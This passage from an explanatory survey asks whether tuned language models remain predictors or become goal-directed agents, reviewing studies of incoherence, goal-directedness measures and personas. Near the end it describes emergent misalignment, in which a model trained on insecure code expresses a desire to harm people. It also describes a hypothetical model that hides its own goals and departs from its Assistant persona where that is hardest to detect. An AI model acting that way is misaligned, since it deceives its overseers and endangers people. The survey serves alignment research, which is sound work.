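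They propose that an agent needs to make its own future output predictable. If each step of a ten-step plan goes as planned 90 percent of the time, the whole plan has a 35 percent chance of staying on track. At 99 percent per step, that chance rises to 90 percent. A predictor can't improve its odds this way because its probabilities have to reflect the real uncertainty about what people write. Consistent with this proposal, the tuned models gave their most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9 while generating text, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models.

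Planning would naturally produce anchor spans, but so would filling in a memorised template. Li and colleagues also found that a tuned model's activations contained more information about its own tokens several steps ahead, which they note is partly because its text is more repetitive and so easier to predict. Changing the planned ending and checking whether the earlier text changes to fit it would be a better test of planning.

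### When a predictor underrates its own future moves

A perfect predictor can also make a poor agent, and the kind of mistake it makes could help identify it. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues illustrate this with a card game in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024). A player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. A sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and all other sequences lose.

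Suppose a model has learned to predict players who choose cards at random, and a researcher asks it for the first card of a player who goes on to win. One in eight random players wins by choosing three diamonds, and one in four starts with a heart and wins. The correct prediction is therefore a two-in-three chance that the winner started with a heart. But a player who could be sure of choosing diamonds later should always start with a diamond. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The model chooses its first card as if a random player will choose the rest, although the model itself would choose them correctly. A larger model or more data of the same kind would not help, because the prediction is already correct.

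Training the model on its own winning games does help, because the games now show what the model does after a diamond. The odds of starting with a diamond double in each round:

| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random player | 50% | 38% |
| Model asked for a winner's moves | 33% | 67% |
| After one round of retraining | 50% | 75% |
| After two rounds | 67% | 83% |
| After three rounds | 80% | 90% |
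| After four rounds | 89% | 94% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this procedure leads to optimal play in any game with finitely many positions and moves, a fixed length and a win-or-lose reward, if the original players sometimes tried every move. They measure incoherence as the KL divergence between the model's moves when it is asked for a winner's play and its moves when it is not, summed over all positions. In theory this sum falls to zero, because eventually every game is a win.

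The experimental evidence is mixed. A small transformer was trained on every possible game of noughts and crosses, asked for winning play against random opponents, and retrained twice on its own games. Its average score when it moved first rose from 0.71 to 0.83, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as a half. Its measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. The theorem guarantees a decrease only in the long run, so the final rise doesn't contradict it, but the experiment can't show that lower incoherence caused the better play.

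A related error, which earlier researchers called auto-suggestive delusion, can arise when a model learns from the actions of someone who has information it lacks. If a trader privately knows whether a stock will rise, and so always makes a profit, a model that sees only the trades will learn that buying leads to profit. When it generates its own decision to buy, it will then predict a profit, as if its guess were evidence of private knowledge. Retraining a model on its own attempts at a simple padlock puzzle reduced a measure of this error from 1.39 to 0.18 nats. Its success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent, so the model had mainly learned that its guesses could fail.

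A researcher could test for predictor-policy incoherence by showing a model records of random players and asking it to win the card game. Starting with a heart would suggest that the model is predicting, but an unreliable agent should also start with a heart. If an agent chooses each later card correctly with probability q, a diamond is the better start only when q² is above one half, or q is above about 71 percent, so the researcher would need to measure q first. Starting with a diamond is even harder to interpret, because a model can work out the best play by reasoning in words. Reward training also uses the model's own outputs, so it should reduce this incoherence whether or not the model acquires goals.

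### Measuring goal-directedness

Other researchers try to measure goal-directedness itself, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) reviews several of these measures. MacDermott and colleagues measure how directed a system is towards a goal by how much the goal helps to predict its behaviour. Suppose a mouse in a maze turns towards some cheese at 90 of 100 junctions, each with two exits. Predicting 50 percent for each exit gives a log loss of 0.69 nats per junction, while predicting 90 percent for the exit towards the cheese gives 0.33. The difference measures how much the goal of reaching the cheese helps to predict the mouse's turns.

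A simulator would also score highly on such a measure when it plays a character with a goal. If a prompt asks for a pirate who is looking for gold, the goal of finding gold will help predict the text. To attribute that goal to the model, a researcher would have to show that it still helps predict the text when the prompt asks for a different character.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish having a goal from being able to reach it. They measure a model's abilities on separate parts of a task, then work out how well it would do on the whole task if it used them fully. For instance, if a model completes two independent parts of a task 90 and 80 percent of the time, using those abilities fully should let it complete the whole task 72 percent of the time. A rate of 40 percent would suggest that the model isn't fully applying its abilities.

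Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined tests of behaviour with measurements of internal activations. They gave gpt-oss-20b, a tuned reasoning model, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. It chose optimal moves less often on larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not simply favouring certain directions.

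When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This is the study's most useful result for distinguishing predictors from agents, because a predictor of how people play games would probably make the same mistake. But a person who wanted to reach the goal might also pick up a key just in case.

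Arghal and colleagues trained small networks to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. These networks identified about 70 percent of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 percent were optimal on the reconstructed one. The researchers take this as a sign that many mistakes come from an inaccurate internal map rather than from not pursuing the goal. Some of the agreement is probably due to chance, since two of the four moves are optimal from most squares of an open grid. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one (87 against 83 percent).

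A decoder reading the model's activations before it reasoned also predicted its next five moves exactly in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for random guesses. But activations can contain a plan that has no effect on behaviour. Replacing the activations with those from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place changed the model's choice of move only when done in every layer at once and at particular points in the text.

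Even a stronger causal result would not settle whether the model is an agent, because a simulator predicting the moves of someone heading for a goal also has to represent the map, the goal and the likely route. Arghal and colleagues cite a model trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello, which developed an internal representation of the board that influenced its predictions.

### Whether goals depend on the observer

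Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, any food or relief from hunger, and its behaviour may fit all of these goals equally well. If the maze has no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to pursue it as any other. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness describes how well the researcher's model fits the system, and several descriptions can be equally valid.

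They argue that looking inside the system does not remove the difficulty, because the same goal can take many internal forms. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This result fits their argument, but it is weak evidence that goals can't be detected from a system's internals. Networks that do the same thing can have very different weights, so other measurements, such as activations on chosen inputs, might still have identified the task.

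Their objection is a good reason to distrust any single score for how goal-directed a model is, but a weaker reason to distrust comparisons between specific hypotheses. A researcher can compare the hypothesis that the model imitates whoever the prompt implies with the hypothesis that it pursues a particular outcome whatever the prompt, and check which has the lower log loss on new prompts. The result depends on which goals the researcher thought to include, but it can still show which hypothesis gives better predictions. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may have practical uses and recommend watching how systems behave in realistic simulations.

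### Whether reward-tuned models are still predictors

Hubinger and colleagues use the term "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" for the idea that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) leaves a model a predictor and only changes what it predicts, much as adding "The following reply is from a helpful expert" to every prompt would. They consider the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain". If it is true, developers can make a tuned model safer by choosing a safe condition for it to predict under. If tuning has instead produced a goal-directed agent, developers have no reason to expect a different condition to stop it from pursuing its goal.

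The reward-tilting formula gives the hypothesis some mathematical support. It multiplies the base model's probability for each response by a factor that depends on the reward, just as Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by the probability of the evidence. But the formula only describes which outputs are best under the training objective, and it would be the same for a predictor and for an agent that produced those outputs for its own reasons. The change from the base model can also be very large. If β is 0.1 and a response earns one more unit of reward than every alternative, its probability can rise from 0.1 percent to about 96 percent. Calling the result a prediction is formally correct but gives little information about how the model will behave.

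Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways in which reward tuning could turn a predictor into an agent. In the first, the model starts by predicting a very helpful agent. Training then removes everything that doesn't contribute to reward and leaves only the goal-pursuing machinery that the model had used to predict people. In the second, training favors an agent with a simple goal because it takes less information to encode than a detailed description of the right kind of helpful character. Prompting avoids this second problem because the prompt supplies the description, which a tuned model would have to store in its weights.

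They suggest keeping the model a good general predictor by mixing ordinary pretraining into the reward training or penalising large departures from the base model. Li and colleagues found higher perplexity in tuned models, so ordinary tuning seems to preserve this ability only partly. A model conditioned on being a helpful assistant should predict a news article worse, so this result is not clear evidence against the hypothesis. The tuned models also predicted chatbot conversations worse, which is more surprising because conditioning on a kind of text normally makes that text easier to predict. However, the condition may be closer to "a reply that graders would rate very highly", which could make ordinary chatbot replies less likely.

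Recent research on personas, the consistent characters that a model can play, mostly favours the hypothesis. Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that tuning selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about the kind of character that would write it. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also makes it express a desire to harm people. The wider harm disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. The code is essentially the same, but it no longer suggests a malicious author. A simpler possible explanation is that a model trained on those prompts learns to write insecure code only on request and leaves the rest of its behaviour unchanged.

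Evidence from inside the model supports the same conclusion. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Adding directions from early in pretraining to the activations of the final tuned model still changed how strongly it expressed those traits. The researchers conclude that tuning draws out existing personas instead of creating new ones. The result shows that tuned models reuse the representations they learned as predictors, but an agent could reuse them too, so tuning may still have added goals.

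Other work suggests that "selecting" a character oversimplifies what tuning does. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the view that tuning assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, which may give it values its developers never intended. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that training models on third-person stories about human characters could transfer those characters' traits to the Assistant. The stories contained no direct evidence about the Assistant's character, so a predictor that kept its characters separate would have learned about the people in them without changing how it portrayed the Assistant.

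Marks and colleagues contrast two views of what lies behind the Assistant. In the first, the language model has its own goals and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. In the second, the model has no goals and runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program. Most of the evidence about personas concerns the Assistant's behavior and the model's internal representations of it, which could be much the same under both views. A model with its own goals would have to depart from the Assistant's character at some point, probably where doing so was most useful and hardest to detect.

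Anthropic says it is unsure whether tuning also gives models goals beyond producing plausible text, and whether the persona account will hold for future models with longer and more intensive tuning. Researchers could start to investigate the second question with a model family whose developers release every training stage. If heavy reward training weakens the Assistant's link to pretrained characters, stories about people and trait directions from early pretraining should both change the Assistant less at later stages.
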